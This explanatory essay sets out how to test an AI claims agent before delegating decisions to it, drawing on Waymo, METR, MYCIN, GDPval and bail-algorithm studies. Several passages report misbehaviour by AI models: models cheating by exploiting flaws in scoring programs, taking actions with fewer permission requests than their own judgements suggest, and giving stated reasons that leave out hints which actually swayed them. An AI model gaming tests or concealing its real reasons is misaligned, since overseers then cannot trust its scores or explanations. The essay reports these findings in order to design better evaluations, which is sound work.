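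Epic revised the tool in 2022, so the 2021 result no longer applies to what it sells. Epic also advised hospitals to train the tool on their own patients before using it, which should help with differences between hospitals. But a hospital that does this has its own version, and it can't learn how well that version works from Epic's figures or Michigan's.

Sellers' own tests are also weaker evidence when nobody else can repeat them. The seller picks the hospitals, the definition of sepsis and the period in which an alert counts as a prediction, and may make reasonable choices that all happen to favour the product. Waymo also has an incentive to make its product look good, and the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) mentions sceptics who suspect companies of underreporting incidents. But Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes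 it counted, so other researchers can redo the calculation, and IIHS reached a broadly similar result using a different method.

### What counts as a success

Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before, largely because it had more cars on the road. The Los Angeles Times reports that its crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. But a 2025 change to federal rules let companies stop reporting the most minor bumps, so some of that drop may come from counting fewer kinds of crashes.

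The definition matters even more for AI agents, because they can appear to succeed without doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. A model cheats when, for instance, it exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger numbers are doubtful.

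Someone deciding whether to delegate should count cheating on a test as failure. Live claims have no scoring program to exploit, so passing a test by exploiting one is no evidence that the model can do the work. The office should also count attempts to cheat separately, since a model that games a test may take improper shortcuts with real files.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. Time horizons are far shorter at 80% success, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 93% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. It will complete a ten-step task about half the time, but it will reach 80% success only on tasks of three steps or fewer.

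Zhu and Cai add that the tasks in the original time horizon research are cleaner than most real work, and that the time a task takes a person isn't how long someone can safely leave an agent alone. They also point to a benchmark in which agents that sometimes completed a service task did much worse when they had to succeed on every one of several attempts. The benefits office needs this stricter standard because two claimants with the same documents should get the same answer.

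### Whose decisions the record counts

Many systems start out with people checking their work, and the natural thing to record is what finally reached the customer. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, shows how misleading that can be. If reviewers check everything and catch a share c of the system's errors, then:

corrected success rate = raw success rate + (1 − raw success rate) × c

In his example, the system is right 66.7% of the time on its own, and reviewers catch 70% of its errors. Their corrections raise the rate to 90%, which makes the system look 35% more competent than it is. An office that saw only the 90% might decide it no longer needed the reviewers. Its error rate would then rise from one case in ten to one in three.

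Good reviewers can also hide a decline in the system's performance. If they correct 90% of its errors and its success rate drops from 80% to 60%, the success rate after review only drops from 98% to 96%. The system is making twice as many mistakes, but the main visible change is that the reviewers have more to correct.

Cutting back on review has limits too. If a system is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the output they check, Azevedo calculates that they must check at least 85% of it for 80% of final decisions to be right. The paper is a preprint based on theory and simulations, and real reviewers won't catch a constant share of errors. They may also "correct" some decisions that were right. But the basic point is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the rest of his theory.

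So the office should save each of the agent's decisions before anyone edits it. Counting overrides isn't enough, because the reviewer overrides only the mistakes she notices. In the example above, counting overrides would give an error rate of 23%, when the true rate is 33%. To estimate the true rate, somebody has to fully check a random sample of cases, including those the reviewer approved, without knowing what the agent or the reviewer decided.

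Human help can also be part of a system's normal operation. Waymo's cars can contact remote staff for information in unusual situations, so the company's record reflects the work of both. That record fairly describes the service unless the company cuts the number of remote staff.

### Past cases, shadow trials and limited live use

Tests should run from the cheapest and safest to the most realistic, because each one limits how much harm the next can do.

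The office can start with past claims for which senior caseworkers have established the right answer. Past cases are easy to test on, and testers can include as many rare, difficult ones as they can find. Fatal crashes are too rare to study by waiting for them, so Waymo's researchers reconstructed past ones from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put their software in the place of a driver. By Waymo's account, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. But a collection of human crashes contains only situations in which people failed, so it has few examples of mistakes that a driverless car might make and a person wouldn't, such as driving into a construction closure that most people would recognise.

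The next step is a shadow trial, in which the agent decides new claims as they arrive but the office only records its decisions. Caseworkers decide the same claims without seeing the agent's answers, which might sway them. Senior caseworkers then check every disagreement. They also check a random sample of the agreements, because the agent and the caseworker can make the same mistake. Because the claims are new, the agent can't have seen them in training, and they come with the missing pages and odd documents that old, tidied files may lack. The trial can also measure the caseworkers' errors to fill in the human baseline.

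To bound the error rate at 1% for each kind of claim, the office needs about 300 results of each kind with no errors. It should also count wrong refusals separately from wrong payments, since an agent could refuse too many people and still have high overall accuracy.

A shadow trial can't show the consequences of the agent's own decisions. If a system would release a defendant whom the judge jails, no one learns how he would have behaved if released, so selective labels are as much of a problem as before. Running driving software silently alongside a human driver doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to the software's choices. AI agents may also behave differently when they can act. Pochampally's models asked for permission less often when carrying out tasks than their own judgements suggested, so the office should have the agent work through the whole claim with simulated tools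 rather than just state what it would do.

Only limited live use can fill that gap. Kalra and Paddock similarly concluded that some uncertainty about self-driving cars will remain after every test, so a pilot may be essential before widespread use. The office could begin with approvals in one district, since mistaken approvals are easier to correct than mistaken refusals, and keep checking a random sample.

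The earlier tests help the office decide how large the pilot should be. If 300 results without an error have put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, a pilot of 500 similar claims should produce no more than about five wrong decisions on average. Before starting, the office can ask whether it could find the affected claimants and correct their payments.

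## Testing competence where experts disagree about the right answer

The benefits office kept late claims away from its agent because they depend on whether the claimant had "good reason" for the delay. Suppose a woman applies five weeks late because her mother was dying. Some caseworkers would accept that, and others would ask why she couldn't have filled in the form in week three. If the office ever wants the agent to decide these claims, it will have no agreed answers to test the agent against.

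For decisions like this, Moor advised relying more on the reasons, as a physician could with MYCIN's explanations of its antibiotic advice. MYCIN's developers instead tested it by hiding its reasons from the judges and counting how many of its prescriptions the judges accepted.

### Three evaluations of MYCIN

The 75% acceptance rate that Moor cites matches the first two evaluations, which members of the team describe in *The Problem of Evaluation*. Edward Shortliffe ran the first for his 1974 dissertation. He asked five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, where the team was developing MYCIN, to review its advice on 15 patients with bacteria in their blood. They approved of just under 75% of it. In the second, ten specialists, half from other institutions, reviewed 15 patients' charts, and approval was again about 75%.

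The team found this figure hard to interpret. They had wanted a majority of experts to approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90% of cases before doctors used it, but they didn't know whether a human consultant could reach 90%. The judges also knew they were assessing a computer and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard. One objected that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was, which you would have to see the patient to judge.

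The team counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when they all turned out to be wrong. Patient outcomes wouldn't have settled whether its choices were right, because people with serious infections sometimes die despite the best treatment and sometimes recover despite the wrong one. A doctor can also sensibly treat the four most likely bacteria and then find that the patient has a rare fifth one that no expert would have expected.

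For the third evaluation, Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), hid the computer among human prescribers:

1. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. They had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases, with no more than three viral ones.
2. The researchers ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case, which stopped at the point where treatment began. They made no changes to the program.
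3. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. They could use textbooks and had no time limit. The researchers added the treatment that each patient had really received, which made ten prescriptions per case.
4. They put the prescriptions into one format, shuffled them and sent them to eight specialists at other institutions who had published on meningitis. These judges didn't know that one prescriber was a computer program.
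5. Each judge wrote down a treatment of their own, then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

The result was 800 ratings, 80 for each prescriber.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases where most judges accepted the prescription | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 of 10 | 0 |
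| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. A statistical test indicated that the judges were very unlikely to have rated all ten prescribers equally well. That is unsurprising given the student's score of 30%, and it doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The table does support the conclusion that MYCIN did about as well as they did on ten hard cases of one disease, working from written summaries.

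The prescribers rank differently in the last column. Specialist 5 had the lowest rating of the faculty but never missed a treatable infection, while specialist 1 had the highest and missed one. The hospital's own doctors missed none, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. If the researchers had counted only the infections covered, they would have rewarded doctors for prescribing more drugs than necessary.

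### How much the judges disagreed

In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four of the judges had chosen penicillin too. The other four had chosen to add a second drug until the laboratory identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's prescription unacceptable. If one of them had accepted it, MYCIN would have had a majority in eight cases instead of seven.

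Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalyzed the data to see how common such splits were. Two judges picked at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight judges agreed.

The 59% is worse than it sounds. The judges accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, or 53.5%. Two people who accepted that share at random, without reading the cases, would agree with each other this often:

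0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50

So the experts agreed only about nine percentage points more often than people marking at random.

Letsinger looked for a pattern in the judges' disagreement that he could correct for. He considered whether some judges were stricter than others, whether they belonged to different schools of thought, and whether a few odd cases caused most of the disagreement, but none of these explained much. He also found 37 plainly inconsistent ratings. In 15 of them, a judge had rejected a prescription identical to their own, and in the other 22, a judge had rated identical prescriptions differently. This probably happened because the judges could see the doses, which the researchers had told them to ignore.

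Disagreement like this makes it harder for a test to tell good systems from bad ones. Suppose one system chooses a good treatment 90% of the time and another 70%, but half of the judges' marks are in effect random. The better system will score about 70% (half of 90 plus half of 50) and the worse one 60%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, and detecting a gap half the size takes roughly four times as many cases. With ten cases, only large differences stand out, such as the one between the student and the specialists. Yu and colleagues give the small number of cases as their main limitation, and explain that each judge already had to rate 100 prescriptions. They also think routine cases would have produced more agreement, so specialists probably disagree less about ordinary patients than the 59% suggests.

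Disagreement among experts also lowers the highest score that anyone can reach. To estimate that limit, Letsinger scored the judges themselves. Where a judge's own treatment matched one of the ten prescriptions, he used the other judges' ratings of that prescription as the judge's score. The judges, who were national experts, averaged 70% on these hard cases, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN, which scored 65%. The team's hope of 90% was therefore probably unrealistic for any doctor or program. Moor reports a figure of 75% without this comparison.

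More judges would reduce the noise but would not correct mistakes that the judges share. If a program detects something that the whole profession has missed, a panel from that profession will mark it down.

### What is left of Moor's claim

Moor was right that fuzzy standards make a clear record hard to build. Still, the meningitis study produced a clear record of how often experts accept a prescriber's decisions, without showing its judges any justifications. MYCIN's 65% is informative only when compared with the specialists' 55.5% average and the judges' 70%.

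Such a record is less useful to a doctor who has MYCIN's advice about one patient. She may know that experts would accept about two thirds of its prescriptions, but she needs to know whether they should accept this one. Here the reasons for the advice can help, as Moor expected. In the meningococcal case, the four-to-four vote doesn't help her, but comparing MYCIN's reasons for treating penicillin as sufficient with the case for a second drug might.

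Justifications are therefore more useful for checking a single decision than for measuring general competence. But this depends on the reasons being good evidence, which was easier to assume with MYCIN than it is now.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval applies blind comparison to a much wider range of work. Professionals from 44 occupations in nine industries helped write tasks based on real work, such as producing documents, slides and spreadsheets. Experts then compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

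CoinGeek reported that in the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 38.8%. In later results, the top model won or tied about 74% of the time. AI Prompt Packs' *GPT-5.4 Matches Human Experts Across 44 Professional Occupations* gives 83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but it is a marketing page, so it is weaker evidence than published test results.

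The percentages on this scale count every tie in the model's favour, so 50% does not mean equality with professionals, though people often read it that way. Suppose the experts call a tie in a fifth of the comparisons. Two equally good workers would then each win 40% of the time and "win or tie" 60% of the time, so a model that scores 52% could be the weaker worker. This is much less likely at 74%, since two equal workers would need to tie in almost half the comparisons to score that high.

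Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version, in which the models can search the web and run commands on a computer. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, it turns blind comparisons of pairs of outputs into Elo ratings, a system invented for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a competitor rated d points above another can expect to win this share of their contests:

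1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rating at 1890, according to Artificial Analysis. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. An employer can use these ratings to choose between models, but not to judge whether the work is good enough to use, because the best of several poor reports would still win.

OpenAI's percentages have a milder form of the same problem, because a model can lose a comparison either for ugly slides or for inventing a figure in a set of accounts. Someone deciding whether to delegate would want to know how much of the other 26% comes from each kind of loss. The MYCIN judges could mark a prescription as unacceptable, and the researchers separately counted the cases where the drugs would have missed the infection.

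Disguising who did the work is also harder. Yu and colleagues could put a list of drugs into a standard format without losing anything, but judges who have seen many AI-written documents may guess from a slide deck's style where it came from. A high average across 44 occupations is weak evidence of competence in any one of them. The public set has 220 tasks, or five per occupation on average, which is half as many as the MYCIN team used for a single disease.

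### When the stated reasons aren't the real ones

Joseph Weizenbaum held that computers ought not to serve as judges, however able they were. Moor replied that people could assess even a computer judge by reading the reasons for its rulings, which he suggested might range from detailed legal precedents to "a superb philosophical theory of justice". But a language model, like a good lawyer, can argue either side of a close case, so a persuasive opinion is poor evidence that the ruling is right.

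Researchers can check whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones by asking it a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint must have influenced its answer. But the model often justifies C on the merits without mentioning the professor. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer do this too, although how often varies with the model and the kind of hint.

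People, too, can give reasons that leave out the cause of a decision. Moor pointed out that we often choose our food and clothes without being aware of why, and that companies spend a lot of money on finding out the causes. A caseworker who is short with a claimant because she slept badly won't put that in the file. But a single computer agent may apply the same hidden cause to every claim in the country, while different caseworkers' bad nights mostly affect different claimants.

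A hidden cause matters less to someone judging a single decision than to someone predicting the next one.

Suppose the benefits agent refuses a late claim on the ground that the claimant had recovered three weeks before he applied. It accepts another claim with the same dates on the ground that the illness was serious. Each ground is reasonable. If the agent is really responding to how fluently the claimants write, neither explanation shows this, and someone would have to compare the two files to find out.

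The office can test for this directly by rewriting the covering letter of a late claim in clumsier English, with every fact unchanged, and seeing whether the decision changes. Unlike the layoff test, this one changes something that ought not to matter. A court could do the same to a language model by changing the defendant's nationality in a case where it has no legal relevance. Neither test needs access to the inside of the model or depends on the model's explanations of its decisions.

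### The dispute over opaque systems

Philosophers of medicine have argued about whether doctors may rely on systems whose workings nobody can follow. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a view they call computational reliabilism. They argue that transparency isn't always necessary, since people can't follow most complex computations step by step, and that a doctor has good reason to believe a system's results if there is good evidence that the system is reliable. Moor makes a similar point about the bettor who keeps picking winners.

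Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that being justified in believing something isn't enough to justify acting on it. A doctor may be right to believe that a patient has cancer based on a reliable system's output, but whether she is right to give him chemotherapy also depends on moral considerations. They acknowledge that Durán and Jongsma limit their claim in this way, but add that in medicine it isn't always clear which considerations are about evidence and which are about values. The other commentators had doubts too, and in Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* the most prominent shared worry is whether reliability can substitute for transparency.

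The argument from reliability is strongest where standards are clear. A biopsy can show whether a liver test was right, so the test can build a record of accuracy, but no laboratory can confirm whether a particular man should have chemotherapy. A system that recommends treatments can be reliable only in the sense that experts usually accept its recommendations, and the MYCIN judges agreed with one another 59% of the time. Where standards are fuzzy, then, reliability gives defenders of opaque systems less support, even before we consider the step from belief to action.

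Some philosophers argue that seeing inside the system is the wrong thing to ask for. In their example, a man with late-stage cancer comes from a culture where shared meals are central to life. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would take away his enjoyment of food. His doctor leans towards chemotherapy, while a system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, which happens to correlate with what patients like him want. If the doctor could see inside the system, she would learn that ethnicity had counted, and she might reject a recommendation that was right for him. She needs to know why it is right, which is that chemotherapy would take away the thing he values most. They would have a second model write out that reason, even if the first model reached its answer some other way.

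This fits the distinction between judging a decision and predicting the next one. Their example concerns only whether palliative care is right for this patient. They accept that finding hidden bias requires somebody to audit many decisions and compare the reasons given for similar cases, which is roughly what the office would do with its pairs of late claims.

A fluent argument can talk people into a bad decision, and the danger is greater when experts disagree about the right one. If an answer is clearly wrong, such as giving a patient a drug he is allergic to, any argument for it may have to contain a false fact or a faulty step. People may well catch that error, because they may find mistakes in other people's reasoning more easily than they avoid them in their own. This is much less reassuring when careful experts split four to four, because neither side's argument need contain an error.

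Their proposal also assumes that a person reads the argument and decides whether to accept it. If the agent acts alone, the claimant gets the refusal letter before anyone has read the argument.

How far an explanation should count against a better record depends on how good the record is. Suppose one system is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, and another is right 80% of the time and explains itself. They disagree on a yes-or-no question, so exactly one is right. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the silent system are:

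(0.99 × 0.20) : (0.01 × 0.80) ≈ 25 : 1

A doctor should side with the system that explains itself only if the explanation is strong enough to outweigh those odds, such as by pointing to a test result that rules out the other answer. Under fuzzy standards, nobody has a 99% record to weigh against the explanation. The odds are much closer to even, so the explanation has more influence in the cases where it is hardest to check.

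### A blind comparison for late claims

If the benefits office wanted to test its agent on "good reason", it could copy most of the meningitis study. It would collect past late claims and remove the outcomes. The agent, several experienced caseworkers and one trainee would decide each claim. Appeals officers from other offices would write down their own decisions and then mark everyone else's, without knowing that a computer had taken part. The trainee is there for the same reason as the medical student. If the appeals officers can't tell her decisions from those of the experienced caseworkers, they probably can't tell good decisions from bad ones.

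The office should work out how often the judges agree before it looks at the agent's score. If they agree little more often than chance, testing more claims will cost a lot and teach the office very little. The more important finding is then that claimants with the same excuse are already getting different answers depending on who opens the file. The remedy is a clearer rule with examples, which may also give some of the late claims a right answer.

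The MYCIN team's mistakes are also worth avoiding. Some judges in their second evaluation took more than a year to return the forms, even though the team paid them a small fee, so the form should ask only two or three things. It should leave out anything the judges are supposed to ignore, and it should repeat a few claims to show how consistent each judge is.

The office can then test the agent's reasons. In a second round, the judges see each decision with the agent's explanation, but for some claims the office has told the agent to argue for the opposite of what it decided, without telling the judges which ones. If the judges accept the reversed decisions about as often as the real ones, the explanations persuade them without helping them tell good decisions from bad, and the office shouldn't count a convincing explanation as evidence of competence.

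## Comparing the system with the people who decide now

If the benefits agent gets 4% of claims wrong in its shadow trial, the office still doesn't know whether to use it. That would be a poor result if the office's caseworkers get 2% wrong and a good one if they get 10% wrong. The office has to fill in the human baseline, which is still blank in its statement.

The agency should measure its own caseworkers on ordinary days, because the system would replace their decisions. A panel of the country's best experts would set a standard that no claimant gets today, and volunteers from the internet would probably set one that is too easy to beat.

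### The same cases and the same facts

The caseworkers and the agent have to decide the same kind of claim. Suppose the caseworkers get 8% of all claims wrong, while the agent gets 3% wrong on the claims its statement covers. The agent looks much better. But the covered claims are the straightforward ones. If they make up 70% of the total, and the caseworkers get 2% of them wrong and 22% of the others, the caseworkers' overall error rate is still:

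0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 22% = 8%

On the claims that the agent would take over, the caseworkers are better.

Giving the person and the system the same information is harder. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, points out that a score uses only recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge can draw on more than the record, but she is also influenced by noise, such as the defendant's manner or her own tiredness.

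A test that gives people only a tidy summary of each case removes both the extra information and the noise they would have in practice. Many laboratory experiments on predicting crime do this with members of the public. In one, people did about as well as COMPAS, the commercial score for predicting reoffending. But they learned after each prediction whether it was right, which doesn't happen in court. People did considerably worse in experiments without this feedback.

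A test on identical files shows whether the caseworker or the agent uses the file better. To find out what would change in practice, the office has to give each of them what they would have in ordinary work. If a caseworker can normally phone a claimant about a missing payslip, she should be able to phone during the test, and the agent should be able to ask the one question it is allowed.

Details about the people compared with the system belong in the report of the results. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers state how many people took the human version of a test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers also report any differences between the human test and the model's. If they have no human baseline, they explain why and give another point of reference.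 A benefits office could ask its supplier for the same details, and might learn that the people described as caseworkers in a sales brochure were trainees.

### Measuring people's errors and inconsistency

Asking people how they decide isn't enough. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, but they seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described how 75.5% of participants decided.

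To measure errors, the office can check a random sample of its caseworkers' finished claims the same way it checks the agent's. Finished claims are better than a special test because people tend to take more care when they know someone is watching.

Inconsistency is cheaper to measure, since nobody has to work out the right answer. The office sends copies of one claim to two caseworkers. On a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree, so:

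average error rate ≥ disagreement rate / 2

If the two disagree on 18% of claims, they get at least 9% wrong on average. The true figure may be higher, because this method doesn't count claims that both get wrong. It also assumes that each claim has a right answer, so it doesn't work for late claims.

Some courts unintentionally produce similar evidence by assigning cases to judges at random. Large differences between those judges' decisions must then come mostly from the judges rather than the cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers have found extreme differences of this kind in asylum and immigration cases.

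The office also needs enough claims to tell whether the agent or the caseworkers decide more accurately. If both decide the same 1,000 claims, only the claims that exactly one of them gets wrong help answer that. Suppose only the caseworker is wrong on 70 claims and only the agent is wrong on 40. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. With 200 claims, the same error rates would produce a split of 14 to 8. Equally accurate deciders would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

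### Formulas and expert judgement

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before modern AI. They distinguish clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in her head, from mechanical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts the same way every time. In the median study, formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%, according to a 2024 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist.

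The formulas made about a sixth fewer mistakes. Sunstein stresses that this advantage is modest and adds up only because so many people are affected. A median also doesn't show how the formulas would compare with the staff of a particular office, who might be much better or worse than the clinicians in these studies.

Part of a formula's advantage seems to come from consistency. In the bail study described below, researchers trained one model to copy the judges' decisions instead of predicting what defendants would do. That model did better at reducing crime than the judges, perhaps because it applied their usual practices without varying from day to day.

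A system may also predict an outcome better than people do and still be unfit to decide, if neither predicts it well. Sunstein describes a contest in which 160 teams used data on families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict how the families would be doing when the child was 15. For single events, such as whether a parent or other main caregiver had lost a job, the predictions were only slightly better than random.

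### Two bail studies with different answers

The best-known case for replacing human judgement is the New York City bail study. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine learning model on past bail cases and estimated what would have happened if the courts had followed it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, following the model could have cut crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

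The gains were possible because the judges were poor at ranking defendants by risk. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people charged with something minor and treated low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

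These gains come from a simulation that relies on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. Results improved when a model made the decisions in the cases where those mistakes occurred, but whether it should decide every case depended on how one values the different outcomes.

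A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was much less favourable to the system. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula combines these scores with other information, such as the county's resources and tolerance for risk, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of them.

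Random assignment lets the researchers avoid part of the missing-outcome problem. Nobody knows how many people who got cash bail would have behaved well without it. But since chance decided which cases came with a score, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If judges with the score release 20 more of these people per thousand, they must have imposed needless bail on 20 fewer. So the researchers can measure the change in needless bail without knowing the total.

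The study found no significant improvement in the judges' decisions when they saw the score. The score also didn't sway them much. Their decisions matched its recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75.5% when they had.

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the researchers calculated its best and worst possible results. Even the best result involved more needless cash bail than the judges imposed. For violent crime, the score also made more mistakes overall. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts, though this is weak evidence about newer models. The trial data are interim and cover about 40% of the enrolled cases.

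### Why the studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | New York study | Wisconsin trial |
|---|---|---|
| System | A machine learning model that the researchers trained | A points score with a formula that turns it into a recommendation |
| Decision | Release or jail | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Outcome | Mainly missed court dates | Missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, each counted separately |
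| Data | Past cases, with missing outcomes estimated | Live cases, half of them with the score, and missing outcomes bounded |
| Strictness | Model set to match the judges' jailing rate or crime rate | Score used at its own, stricter threshold |

The difference in strictness, shown in the last row, probably explains much of why the two results differ. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of the Wisconsin cases, while the judges imposed it in about 25%. A stricter system will usually impose more needless bail, even if it ranks defendants well. Kleinberg and colleagues removed this difference by making the model as strict as the judges. Their result shows what a good ranking could achieve, while the Wisconsin result shows what would have happened in one county if it had followed the recommendations it received.

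The Wisconsin comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues add up the mistakes like this:

loss = wrong releases + w × needless bail

The weight w is how bad one needless bail is compared with one wrong release, meaning a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judges over the score if w was at least 1.63, and for violent crime if w was at least 0.35. Below those values, the data couldn't show which was better. The evidence didn't favour the score at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

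Many people would consider a violent crime more than three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail. For them, w is below 0.35, and the trial doesn't show whether the judges or the score did better. Kleinberg and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by holding one kind of mistake constant, since almost everyone would prefer less crime with the same number of people in jail.

### When people and systems decide together

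*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether a person working with a good system does better than either alone. It combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

On average, a person and a computer working together did better than the person alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. These differences are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. The results varied widely between experiments, and most of the tasks were in laboratories.

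The effect of combining people with an AI depended on which was more accurate alone. In one set of experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. A manager who compared only people's scores with and without the AI would think the partnership a success, even though letting people overrule the AI lowered accuracy by four points. When the task was to identify birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

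Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If this pattern holds, then as systems improve, more tasks will look like the hotel reviews, where leaving the final decision to a person makes the results worse. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

Nearly all of these experiments predate today's language models. Evidence from courts is still limited. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the Wisconsin trial as the first randomized field trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions, and they conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far.

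More than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their results were better on average, but there were too few to be sure.

When people and a system divide the work, the system that is best across all cases may not be the best one to hand cases to. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model in which a person uses what she knows about a case to decide whether to handle it herself or hand it over completely. In the paper's example, people never use a flight-booking agent for business trips, so its designers should make it good at personal travel, even if it gets worse at business travel. The model is theoretical, but it gives the office another reason to test the agent on the claims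 it will actually get.

### What overrides reveal

Reviewers can show automation bias, accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, or algorithm aversion, rejecting it when it is right. Sunstein notes that people forgive algorithms' mistakes less readily than other people's. He adds that someone who enjoys making decisions may reasonably prefer to make her own. This is a weak excuse for a caseworker, because the claimant lives with the consequences.

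An override rate alone can't show either bias:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| System was right | Correct decision | Possible algorithm aversion |
| System was wrong | Possible automation bias | Mistake caught |

Suppose the agent gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. One reviewer overrides 80 decisions, 50 of which were wrong. She leaves 50 mistakes and adds 30, so the total falls to 80. Another reviewer also overrides 80 decisions, but only 20 of them were wrong. He leaves 80 mistakes and adds 60, so the total rises to 140. On yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer reduces mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are right.

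The table uses the word "possible" because a reviewer who accepts a wrong decision may have made the same mistake without the advice. To detect automation bias, the office has to know what reviewers would have decided on their own, so it should hide the agent's decision in a random share of cases. In Wisconsin, decisions agreed with the score 75.5% of the time, but about 70% would have agreed anyway, so a simple count would have overstated the score's influence.

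A judge may override an algorithm's score because she disagrees about who is dangerous, or because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers intended. Only the first kind of override is evidence of her skill. To separate the two, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated for each judge how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the same share of people.

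A study of 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city found that the judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Their decisions led to misconduct rates that were on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

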